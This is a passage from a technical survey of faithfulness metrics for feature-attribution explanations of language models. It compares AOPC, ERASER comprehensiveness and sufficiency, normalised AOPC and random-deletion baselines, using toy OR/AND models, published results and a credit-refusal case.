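Here $x_{(i)}$ is the input after $i$ deletions. Their comprehensiveness (in MoRF order) and sufficiency (in LeRF order) both cover every number of deletions, from one token to the whole text, so there is no need to choose bins or round percentages.

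The original output $f(x)$ is the same in every term of the formula, so AOPC, the mean fall in output, equals $f(x)$ minus the mean output after deletion. Over the full range of lengths, that mean output is approximately the area under the curve, which is the deletion score. For a given model and set of inputs, ranking methods by highest full-range comprehensiveness should therefore give nearly the same order as ranking them by lowest deletion score, as long as the removal method is the same.

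A full-range average has its own drawbacks. It requires running the model once per token, which is 4,761 runs for an average document in Evidence Inference, compared with five for ERASER's bins. About half of its terms come from inputs that have lost more than half their tokens, where the model's output is hardest to interpret. The last term, for the empty text, is the same for every ranking. The result also depends on the range of scores possible for a given model, which is why Edin and colleagues rescale it.

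### Stopping at 20 per cent

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a shorter range and weighted the points by their spacing. They tested attribution methods on Llama 3.1-8B, a large language model that generates text, with 350 questions about short passages averaging 169 tokens. They prevented the model from attending to 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the passage's tokens and measured the output each time. They divided each result by the result for the intact passage, so every curve starts at 1.

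Write $s_0, \dots, s_5$ for the six shares and $c(s)$ for the rescaled output. Their score is the trapezoidal area divided by the width of the range:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{0.20}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{c(s_i)+c(s_{i-1})}{2}\,(s_i - s_{i-1})$$

The points at 10 and 15 per cent each have a quarter of the weight, and the intact passage has only 2.5 per cent. This avoids the problem with ERASER's divisor, where an extra zero would have a sixth of the weight because there are so few bins.

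When the researchers masked the most influential tokens first, a lower area was better. They measured the output partly by ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the original answer's wording the new answer keeps. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, had an area of 0.609. MACS, the attention-based method the paper proposes, had 0.619, a difference well within the margin of error. AtMan, which suppresses attention to each token and records the effect, had 0.783, and Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, had 0.823.

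Lan and colleagues also masked the least influential tokens first, again up to 20 per cent, where a higher area is better. They report the difference between the two areas as their main faithfulness score. Attention Rollout beat AtMan on this test by 0.906 to 0.838, the reverse of their order in the other test. Both tests masked the same amounts, so the amount masked can't explain the reversal. ERASER's two scores might therefore disagree even if both deleted the same amounts of text.

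Stopping at 20 per cent keeps the edited inputs fairly close to the originals, but it can miss evidence that occurs more than once. In the seven-word sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting at most 20 per cent can remove only one of the three words of praise, so even a perfect ranking would score badly. ERASER's largest bin would remove at least three words, enough to include all the praise.

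The cut-off can also change which method scores higher. For the first pair of methods above, where A scored higher on ERASER's bins, the trapezoidal area over the falls is 0.38 for A and 0.29 for B if the researcher stops at 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, it is 0.44 for A and 0.57 for B.

Published scores thus combine quite different measurements under similar names:

| Work | Amounts deleted for the MoRF score | How the researchers combine the results |
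|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 0 to 100 regions, or up to 15.7 per cent of the image | Sum of falls divided by 101 |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent | Sum of falls divided by 6 |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Top 10 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, without negatively scored tokens | Mean fall |
| Edin and colleagues | Every number of tokens from one to all | Mean fall |
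| Lan and colleagues | 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent | Trapezoidal area under the rescaled output, divided by 0.20 |

### Crossing curves

A method that produces a larger fall at every length scores higher on all of these averages, provided that both methods use the same lengths and weights. The choice of average can change the ranking only when the curves cross. The curves for A and B cross at about 14 per cent, where both falls are 0.42. A is better for shorter deletions and B for longer ones, which is more useful to know than either method's average.

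Plotting the AOPC for each possible stopping point, as Samek and colleagues did, shows some of this, but the crossing appears late because each average includes the earlier falls, where A led. B produces the larger fall from 14 per cent onwards, but its area doesn't overtake A's until the stopping point reaches about 30 per cent. A plot of the falls themselves would show the crossing at 14 per cent.

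Two methods can even have the same average when their falls at each bin are very different. Falls of 0.40 at all five bins add up to 2.00, and so do falls of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.80 and 1.00. In the second case, the ranking's top 5 per cent of tokens would have made no difference to the prediction, a serious fault in an explanation meant to highlight a few words.

Averaging over inputs can also hide differences. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on 90 texts and loses by 0.30 on the other 10. B's average is higher by 0.012, though A is better on 90% of the texts. Reporting the fall at each bin and the share of texts on which each method wins would require no further model runs.

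## What a score is compared with: attainable limits and random deletions

An AOPC of 0.25 means that the output fell by 0.25 on average. Whether that is a good result depends on what other rankings of the same tokens would have scored. If the best possible ranking gets 0.30, then 0.25 is close to perfect, but if the best gets 0.80, then 0.25 is poor. If deleting tokens in random order also gives 0.25, the attribution is no better than chance.

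### Two perfect attributions with different scores

Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two linear models. Each takes four features, which can be 0 or 1, and returns a weighted sum:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When all four features are 1, both models output 1.0. Each feature contributes exactly its weight, so we know the correct attribution, unlike with a neural network. The table shows how far the output falls as we set the features to 0 one by one, in the order given by that attribution.

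| Features deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, most relevant first | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, most relevant first | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| $f_1$, least relevant first | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, least relevant first | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Both attributions are perfectly faithful, but $f_2$ scores better on both comprehensiveness (0.90 to 0.75, higher is better) and sufficiency (0.35 to 0.50, lower is better). This is because $f_2$ gets 0.7 of its output from a single feature, so deleting that feature removes most of the output, while $f_1$ relies on more features. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property in a model, but they want researchers to measure it separately, using entropy (a measure of how evenly the weight is spread). They also show, with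 models built from OR and AND rules, that the way a model combines features affects the scores.

The means in the table are also the lowest and highest comprehensiveness that any ranking can reach, 0.50 and 0.75 on $f_1$ and 0.35 and 0.90 on $f_2$. Even the worst possible explanation of $f_1$ therefore scores 0.50.

### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by these limits. Write $\text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}$ for the lowest score that any ranking can get on a given model and input, and $\text{AOPC}_{\uparrow}$ for the highest:

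$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}{\text{AOPC}_{\uparrow} - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}$$

The worst ranking now gets 0 and the best gets 1, so both perfect attributions have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. A raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 on $f_1$ but 0.64 on $f_2$.

The formula above follows the paper's algorithm. The printed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. That must be a mistake, since Edin and colleagues report positive scores. Scores from the two versions differ by exactly 1, so both rank explanations identically.

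To find the limits, a researcher can try every possible order of deletion. This is quick for four features, which have 24 orders, but 12 tokens have 479 million. The paper's faster version uses beam search, which Zhou and Shah had used to produce explanations. To find the upper limit, the program:

1. deletes each token on its own and keeps the B tokens that cause the largest falls;
2. extends each of these partial orders by every remaining token;
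3. keeps the B orders with the largest total fall so far;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until no tokens are left.

A second search keeps the smallest totals and gives the lower limit.

| Method | Model runs for N tokens | 12 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AOPC | $N$ | 12 | 100 |
| Beam search, B = 5 | $BN^2$ | 720 | 50,000 |
| Exhaustive search | $N!$ | 479,001,600 | More than $10^{157}$ |

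The last row is higher than it needs to be. The model's output depends on which tokens are missing, not on the order of deletion, and 12 tokens have only 4,096 subsets. A program could store the output for each subset and use these outputs to find the exact limits. This wouldn't help with 100 tokens, which have about $10^{30}$ subsets.

With a beam of 5, computing the limits on an A100 GPU took about a minute for an input of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. A researcher can reuse the limits for every attribution method tested on the same model and texts. Edin and colleagues recommend doubling the beam size until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough on most datasets, but the AG-News articles needed 1,000, despite a median length of only 37 words. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these articles matter only in combination, so a search with a small beam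 discards the right order too early. When this happens, the computed limits are too close together, and a good attribution can score above 1.

### What normalising changed on trained models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models, which were versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each trained on one of five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST2 contain reviews to classify by sentiment, AG-News contains news articles, and SNLI contains sentence pairs. The researchers scored eight attribution methods, including attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the model's layers.

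Edin and colleagues computed exact limits on 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 words. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. These are the limits used in the example of 0.25 above. The two models differ in both architecture and training data, so we can't tell which caused the gap. Edin and colleagues argue that even retraining the same network from a different random start can change the limits.

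They then used Kendall's coefficient to compare the rankings before and after normalising. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means as many pairs swapped places as kept their order.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
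| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising changed the order of the models more than the order of the attribution methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. For sufficiency on SST2, the coefficient for models was 0.43, which means more than a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places. The AG-News and SNLI figures for models are less reliable because each task had only three models, so a single swap lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.33.

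This is a serious problem for research that compares AOPC across models, for example to argue that a training technique makes a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven such studies, including the one by Hase and colleagues, and warn that the studies' findings may be misleading.

Large differences between models remained after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX's normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the equivalent RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's processing may fit badly with the assumption that features contribute independently, though they haven't tested this.

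### Why the order of methods can change at all

On a single input, normalising can't change which attribution method wins. Suppose methods A and B get AOPC scores of $A_x$ and $B_x$ on input $x$, and let $w_x$ be the distance between the two limits. When we subtract one normalised score from the other, the lower limit cancels:

$$\text{NAOPC}_A - \text{NAOPC}_B = \frac{A_x - B_x}{w_x}$$

Since $w_x$ is positive, the difference keeps its sign. Shanklin and colleagues use the more general fact that shifting scores and multiplying them by a positive factor preserves the ranking of every pair of explanations, provided that the shift and the factor depend only on the model and the input.

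Averages over many inputs are different because $w_x$ varies. A plain average adds up the differences $A_x - B_x$, while a normalised average first divides each one by $w_x$, so inputs with a narrow range count for more. Here is an invented example with two texts:

| | Limits | Raw A | Raw B | Normalised A | Normalised B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
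| Text 2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

A wins on the raw average and B wins on the normalised one, even though normalising doesn't change which method wins on each text. This reversal cannot happen if one method wins on every text, if all the texts have the same range, or if the researcher averages the scores and the limits before normalising.

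Edin and colleagues conclude that a researcher who only wants to rank attribution methods on one model can skip normalising. That seems reasonable given coefficients between 0.81 and 0.99, though these also mean that a few methods changed rank.

Giving more weight to texts with a narrow range isn't always an improvement. If the limits are 0.02 apart, a difference of 0.01 between two methods covers half the scale. Something like this may have happened with GPT-2. It has no mask symbol, so Edin and colleagues replaced deleted tokens with the end-of-text marker. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, and they suspect that this marker in mid-sentence disrupts the model whichever token it replaces. All rankings would then get nearly the same raw score, and normalising would magnify the small differences between them.

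### Comparing with an empty text

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) introduced an earlier normalisation that needs much less computation. They tested whether the words that people mark as evidence score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and found that the scores depended heavily on the model. In five of six datasets, human rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with much simpler and less accurate classifiers. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off.

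Some of this comes from the class a model predicts by default. One dataset, WikiAttack, contains comments by Wikipedia editors, some of which are personal attacks. A polite comment has no attack to mark, so its human rationale is often empty. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so the empty rationale seems to support the prediction almost perfectly.

To correct for this, Carton and colleagues measure the "null difference", which is the fall in probability when the researcher deletes the whole text. With $\Delta$ for this fall, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency as defined earlier, their scores are:

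$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{\Delta}$$

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{\Delta}$$

Higher is better for both normalized scores, and Carton and colleagues clip them to between 0 and 1. Emptying the film review lowered the model's prediction from 0.90 to 0.50, so $\Delta$ is 0.40. For the rationale "truly innovative", normalization changes the sufficiency from 0.06 to 0.85 and the comprehensiveness from 0.60 to 1.5, which they would clip to 1.

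On WikiAttack, this normalisation greatly lowered the sufficiency of rationales for "no attack". On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, deleting human rationales hurt "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions before normalisation. Normalising closed this gap, so Carton and colleagues attributed it to the model's bias. Similar gaps between classes on film reviews and MultiRC did not close.

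This method needs only one extra model run per text, whereas Edin and colleagues have to search for the best and worst orders. It was designed to score a single rationale, not an average over lengths. But an empty text does not give a true limit, as the 1.5 shows. Clipping then hides differences, because any rationale whose deletion lowers the probability by 0.40 or more gets a score of 1.

Dividing by the null difference also doesn't solve the problem of the two linear models. Both output 0 when all their features are 0, so $\Delta$ is 1 for each, and their average comprehensiveness scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90. The division corrects for a model's default prediction but not for how widely its reliance is spread across features.

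Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, averaged these normalised scores over ERASER's five lengths and counted how often a real attribution scored better than random numbers. It did so in 39 per cent of pairs on comprehensiveness and 35 per cent on sufficiency. Both figures are below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, which may be partly due to clipping, since two explanations that both get 0 or both get 1 are tied, and a tie doesn't count in favour of the real attribution.

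### Random deletion as the yardstick

Normalised AOPC measures how far an explanation is from the worst possible ranking, which is easy to beat. A random order is a more demanding baseline. On both linear models, random orders have an average AOPC of 0.625, exactly halfway between the limits. The random average is halfway for any linear model, so a normalised score of 0.5 on such a model means that the attribution is no better than chance. In a neural network, features interact, so the random average can be anywhere between the limits and a researcher has to measure it.

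Several evaluations compare scores with those from random deletions. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, computes AOPC for deleting the most relevant parts first, for deleting the least relevant first, and as an average over several random orders. Lan and colleagues use the difference between two areas as their main score. Their baseline is the same difference computed from two independent random orders, which should be near zero.

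Subtracting the random average still doesn't make scores comparable across models. The perfect attribution improves on the random average by 0.125 on $f_1$ and by 0.275 on $f_2$. Counting how many other orders an attribution beats works better here, because the perfect order beats all 23 others on both models.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use this kind of count in *ICE*. They keep the top 20 per cent of tokens as the rationale, delete the rest, and compare the rationale's score with the scores of 50 random sets of the same size from the same text. The win rate is the share of random sets that the rationale beats. The score is the normalised sufficiency of Carton and colleagues without the clipping.

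In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, an empty text gets 0.50, and the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone get 0.72. These two words keep 0.22 of the 0.28, or 79 per cent. If the pair beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 per cent, which they call strong faithfulness. But their formula gives a p-value of 5/51, or 0.098, so the evidence from this one sentence would be fairly weak. Very short texts also limit the win rate. Five words form only ten pairs, one of which is the rationale itself, and ICE counts a tie as a loss, so even the best pair would win only about 90 per cent of the time.

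Seven language models, four English datasets and two attribution methods (attention and gradients) gave 56 configurations. The average win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of them, 14 of which used gradients. On some film reviews, gradients ranked the word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous" and scored worse than every random set. A raw score alone would not have revealed this. But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45 and 50 per cent, and margins of error for other configurations range from about two to more than five points, so some of the nine may be no different from chance.

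Comparing a rationale with random sets of the same size removes the advantage of longer rationales, but the researcher still has to choose a length, and that choice can change which method scores higher. Basu and Chakraborty tested gradients and attention on German sentiment classification with GPT-2. Gradients had the higher win rate with 10 per cent of the tokens kept (54.5 to 47.2), but attention had the higher rate with 50 per cent kept (66.6 to 42.0).

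A win rate measures how often a rationale beats chance but not by how much, so ICE also reports how many standard deviations the rationale's score is above the random average. On e-SNLI, attention on Llama 3.2 had a lower win rate than gradients on Llama 3.1 (86.4 versus 97.2 per cent) but a larger margin over random (3.77 versus 2.50 standard deviations).

### How often the random yardstick changes the verdict

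Basu and Chakraborty also compared their test, ICE, with ERASER-style scoring on reasoning steps, the sentences that a language model writes before giving its answer. They test a set of steps by either deleting it or keeping only that set, then asking the model for a new answer. They used ten models, six tasks and two metrics (comprehensiveness and sufficiency), for 120 configurations. An explanation passed the ERASER-style test if its comprehensiveness was above 0.5, and it passed ICE if its win rate was above 55 per cent.

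The verdicts differed in 53 configurations, or 44 per cent. In 49 of these, the explanation passed the ERASER-style test but failed ICE. Basu and Chakraborty describe the 44 per cent as disagreement on comprehensiveness, but 53 is 44 per cent of all 120 configurations, and their examples include both metrics. These are some of the comprehensiveness results:

| Model and task | Raw comprehensiveness | Win rate | ERASER-style verdict | ICE verdict |
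|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, common sense | 0.95 | 19 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Llama-70B, sentiment | 0.86 | 20 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen-32B, mathematics | 0.97 | 42 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Gemini 3, mathematics | 0.73 | 56 per cent | Pass | Pass |
| Kimi, medicine | 0.48 | 53 per cent | Fail | Fail |

Their explanation is that deleting any steps damages the output, so random steps score highly too. Another of their papers, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), gives some idea of how much this depends on the model. Deleting reasoning sentences one at a time on a sentiment task changed the answer 88.3 per cent of the time with OpenAI's o4-mini but only 0.1 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4. A randomly chosen sentence would therefore usually pass a test with a cut-off of 0.5 for o4-mini, but almost never for GPT-5.4. This means a fixed cut-off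 on the raw score mostly separates models rather than good and bad explanations.

Basu and Chakraborty chose both cut-offs, since ERASER reports scores without a pass mark, and the 44 per cent would change with other choices. If ICE's cut-off were 50 per cent, Kimi on medicine would become a disagreement in the opposite direction. If the ERASER-style cut-off were 0.90, Llama-70B on sentiment would fail both tests. The direction of the disagreements probably depends less on the cut-offs, since examples such as 0.95 against 19 per cent are far from both.

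Even so, a win rate of 19 per cent could be due to ties rather than to the chosen steps mattering less than random ones. If almost every deletion changes the answer, the chosen and random steps will often tie, and ICE counts ties as losses. Reporting the average random score and the number of ties next to each raw score would show which explanation is right.

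## Theory: why valid metrics can prefer opposite explanations

When comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about a trained network, the cause could be a strange edited text, a rounding rule, or the different amounts of text that the two scores delete. A model with four features is small enough to rule these out. Edin and colleagues describe two such models, in which every feature is either on (1) or off (0):

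$$f_{\text{OR}}(x) = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_{\text{AND}}(x) = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the OR model adds 0.7 if at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is on, and 0.3 if at least one of $x_3$ and $x_4$ is on. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the AND model adds each amount only if both features in its pair are on. Both models output 1.0 when all four features are on and 0 when all are off. To delete a feature, we switch it off.

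### Opposite preferences on four features

Here are the scores of two rationales of the same length when all four features start on:

| Model | Rationale | Output with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| OR | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
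| AND | $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| AND | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

On the OR model, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ has perfect sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. The model produces its full output from these two features alone, but it also does so from $x_2$ and $x_4$, so deleting the rationale doesn't change the output. Sufficiency therefore ranks $\{x_1, x_3\}$ above $\{x_1, x_2\}$, while comprehensiveness ranks them the other way round. On the AND model, both rankings are reversed.

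The OR model has redundancy because either member of a pair is enough. A rationale with one feature from each pair therefore has good sufficiency, but comprehensiveness rises only when the rationale contains a whole pair. The AND model has joint necessity because it needs both members. Deleting one feature from each pair therefore removes the whole output, but sufficiency improves only when the rationale contains a whole pair. The three words of praise in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" behave roughly like the OR model. The credit model contains an AND because a short history and high credit use raise the risk only together.

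The two metrics conflict here only for rationales of two features. With one feature, either comprehensiveness or sufficiency gives every rationale the same score. With three, $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ is best or tied for best on both metrics for both models.

### Disagreement requires interaction

A little algebra shows what has to be true of a model for the two metrics to disagree. Write $f(R)$ for the output when only the rationale $R$ is present, $f(\bar{R})$ for the output when only the other features are present, and $f(\varnothing)$ for the output on an empty input. Define the interaction between the rationale and the rest as:

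$$I(R) = f(x) - f(R) - f(\bar{R}) + f(\varnothing)$$

It is zero if the two parts contribute independently, negative if they duplicate each other, and positive if they achieve more together than separately. Adding the definitions of the two metrics gives:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) + \text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(\varnothing) + I(R)$$

If $I(R)$ is zero for every rationale, the sum is constant, so any gain in comprehensiveness comes with an equal improvement in sufficiency, and the metrics agree on every pair of rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this kind of independence as an assumption behind heatmaps and erasure tests. The interaction for $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is −1 on the OR model and +1 on the AND model, while the interaction for $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is 0 on both.

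The equation also implies that whenever the metrics disagree about two rationales for the same input, comprehensiveness prefers the one that interacts more positively with the rest of the input. The rationale that comprehensiveness prefers has the higher score on both metrics, because lower sufficiency scores are better. Its sum is therefore higher, so its interaction must be too. This assumes that the researcher edits the input in the same way for both metrics.

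### Averaging over lengths leaves the conflict in place

Edin and colleagues searched all 24 orders of deletion for the best attainable AOPC scores. On the OR model, these are 0.6 for comprehensiveness and 0.325 for sufficiency. On the AND model, they are 0.925 and 0.65. But no single ranking reaches both of a model's best scores, as two of the rankings illustrate:

| Ranking | OR, comprehensiveness | OR, sufficiency | AND, comprehensiveness | AND, sufficiency |
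|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | **0.600** | 0.400 | 0.850 | **0.650** |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.425 | **0.325** | **0.925** | 0.825 |

(Bold marks the best attainable score.)

On the OR model, a ranking can reach 0.6 only if its top two features are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and can reach 0.325 only if its top two include one feature from each pair. Normalising the scores by their limits doesn't resolve the disagreement, because on a single input it doesn't change how each metric orders the rankings.

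### Three metrics, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders for some model and input. The OR model therefore proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent, but this kind of proof doesn't establish how often metrics disagree on trained networks.

Their own example adds a third metric, explanation infidelity, which tests whether the attribution scores predict changes in the output. The model again has four features and outputs 20 when all are on. Deleting only $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between these four drops and the corresponding attribution scores. For the other two metrics, the rationale is the two highest-scoring features.

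| Attribution | Scores for $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | $\{x_3, x_4\}$ | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. Attribution A predicts every single-feature deletion exactly but comes last on the other two metrics. Its top feature, $x_1$, has a large effect only in combination with others. When only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, the output is 1 out of 20.

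Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the reversals can't come from evidence against the prediction. Dividing all the outputs and attribution scores by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities without changing any ranking. After rescaling, B beats C on sufficiency by only 0.05 (0.65 to 0.70), while C beats B on comprehensiveness by 0.20 (0.95 to 0.75).

### The choices inside a metric

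To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues break a metric into three components. The comparisons are the edited inputs on which the researcher runs the model. The assessment is a rule for what response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight metrics in this form, including these six:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment (higher is better, except for pairs) | Aggregation |
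|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in output | Mean of one value |
| AOPC | The input without its top k features, for several values of k | Fall in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in output, with the sign reversed | Mean of one value |
| Prediction gap on important features | The input with random noise added to its top features | Size of the change, in either direction | Mean |
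| Explanation infidelity | Inputs changed by a chosen set of perturbations | Squared error in the predicted change, with the sign reversed | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | A pair: the fall in output and the group's total attribution | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment and aggregation, and differ only in their comparisons. The choice of k, or of where to place ERASER's bins, therefore determines which edited inputs count as evidence and how much weight each one gets.

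Changing the assessment can matter just as much. Deleting "slightly cursory" from the film review gave a comprehensiveness of −0.06, but the score would be +0.06 if the assessment used only the size of the change.

A metric can also compare the input with other inputs instead of edited copies of it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures sufficiency by checking whether the model gives the same prediction to other inputs that share the property named in the explanation. For example, if an explanation attributes a loan refusal to low income, the model should refuse other applicants with low incomes.

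### Measurement error or an open question

The metrics may disagree because faithfulness is a single property that each measures with some error, in which case researchers should look for the most accurate metric. Or they may disagree because "faithful" is only partly defined, and the rest of its meaning depends on what the explanation is for.

Random error is a poor explanation for the metrics' disagreement on the OR and AND models. Every output is exact, so more careful measurement would give the same scores. There are also only 16 possible inputs, and none is more unusual than another.

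Shanklin and colleagues hold that a rationale's meaning is open to interpretation. All the metrics they reconstruct test an explanation against the model's behaviour, so the metrics share a standard of accuracy. But only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of words is not one. The rationale "great" could mean that the prediction depends on the word "great", or that "great" is enough to produce it. In the earlier example with three words of praise, the first claim is false and the second is nearly true.

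*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) similarly distinguishes sufficient causes from necessary ones. How likely something is to be a sufficient cause depends on whether introducing it would produce the effect in cases where both are absent. For a necessary cause, we start with cases where both are present and ask whether the effect would disappear without it. These two probabilities can differ, and adding words to an empty text can likewise give different results from deleting them from a full one.

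Within language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They studied models with two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could determine the class itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by picking words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another.

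To see whether this was possible in practice, they trained a classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, it predicted one model's decisions with 69 per cent accuracy and another's with 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They note that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions, only that the accepted definition allows it.

Jacovi and Goldberg then list ways a reader might interpret highlighted words, including that the words are sufficient for the decision and that they include all the information behind it. Sufficiency tests the first interpretation fairly directly, and comprehensiveness is closer to the second. They add that different uses may call for different interpretations. Someone disputing a decision may want to show that a certain word played no part in it, and a rationale that is merely sufficient can't show that.

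### What a refusal of credit settles

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on credit refusals, which are subject to legal rules. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the regulation, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

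The procedure under study comes from researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve and divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history and missed payments. To find each factor's share, it uses a method called Baseline Shapley, which switches factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order and averages the score changes from switching that factor. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

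The setting largely determines the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, which favours comparison with the standard for approval. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A reference near the borderline also shows applicants more clearly where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor, which could be well above what an applicant needs for approval.

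How to treat interactions remains open. In the credit model described earlier, Baseline Shapley splits the 4 joint points equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each. Missed payments (3) and inquiries (2.5) have larger shares, so a notice with two reasons names those. We can apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the same numbers, treating each notice as a rationale and replacing a deleted factor with its favourable value:

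| Reasons named | Total Shapley share | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | **4.0** |
| Credit use, missed payments | 5.0 | **7.0** | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The bank's choice scores best on sufficiency. Naming credit use and missed payments scores best on comprehensiveness, because correcting credit use alone removes all 4 joint points. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the credit-use figure were wrong, the bank's notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

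This is a good argument for comprehensiveness in a notice meant to help people find errors, but it doesn't settle how to rank factors with joint effects. If a lender adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a ranking by the effect of correcting single factors would give neither any credit for it. The regulation doesn't specify how to rank joint effects, and neither do Shanklin and colleagues. Their case therefore shows that a purpose can narrow the choice of metric, but not that it will always leave just one.

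### Could there be one property after all?

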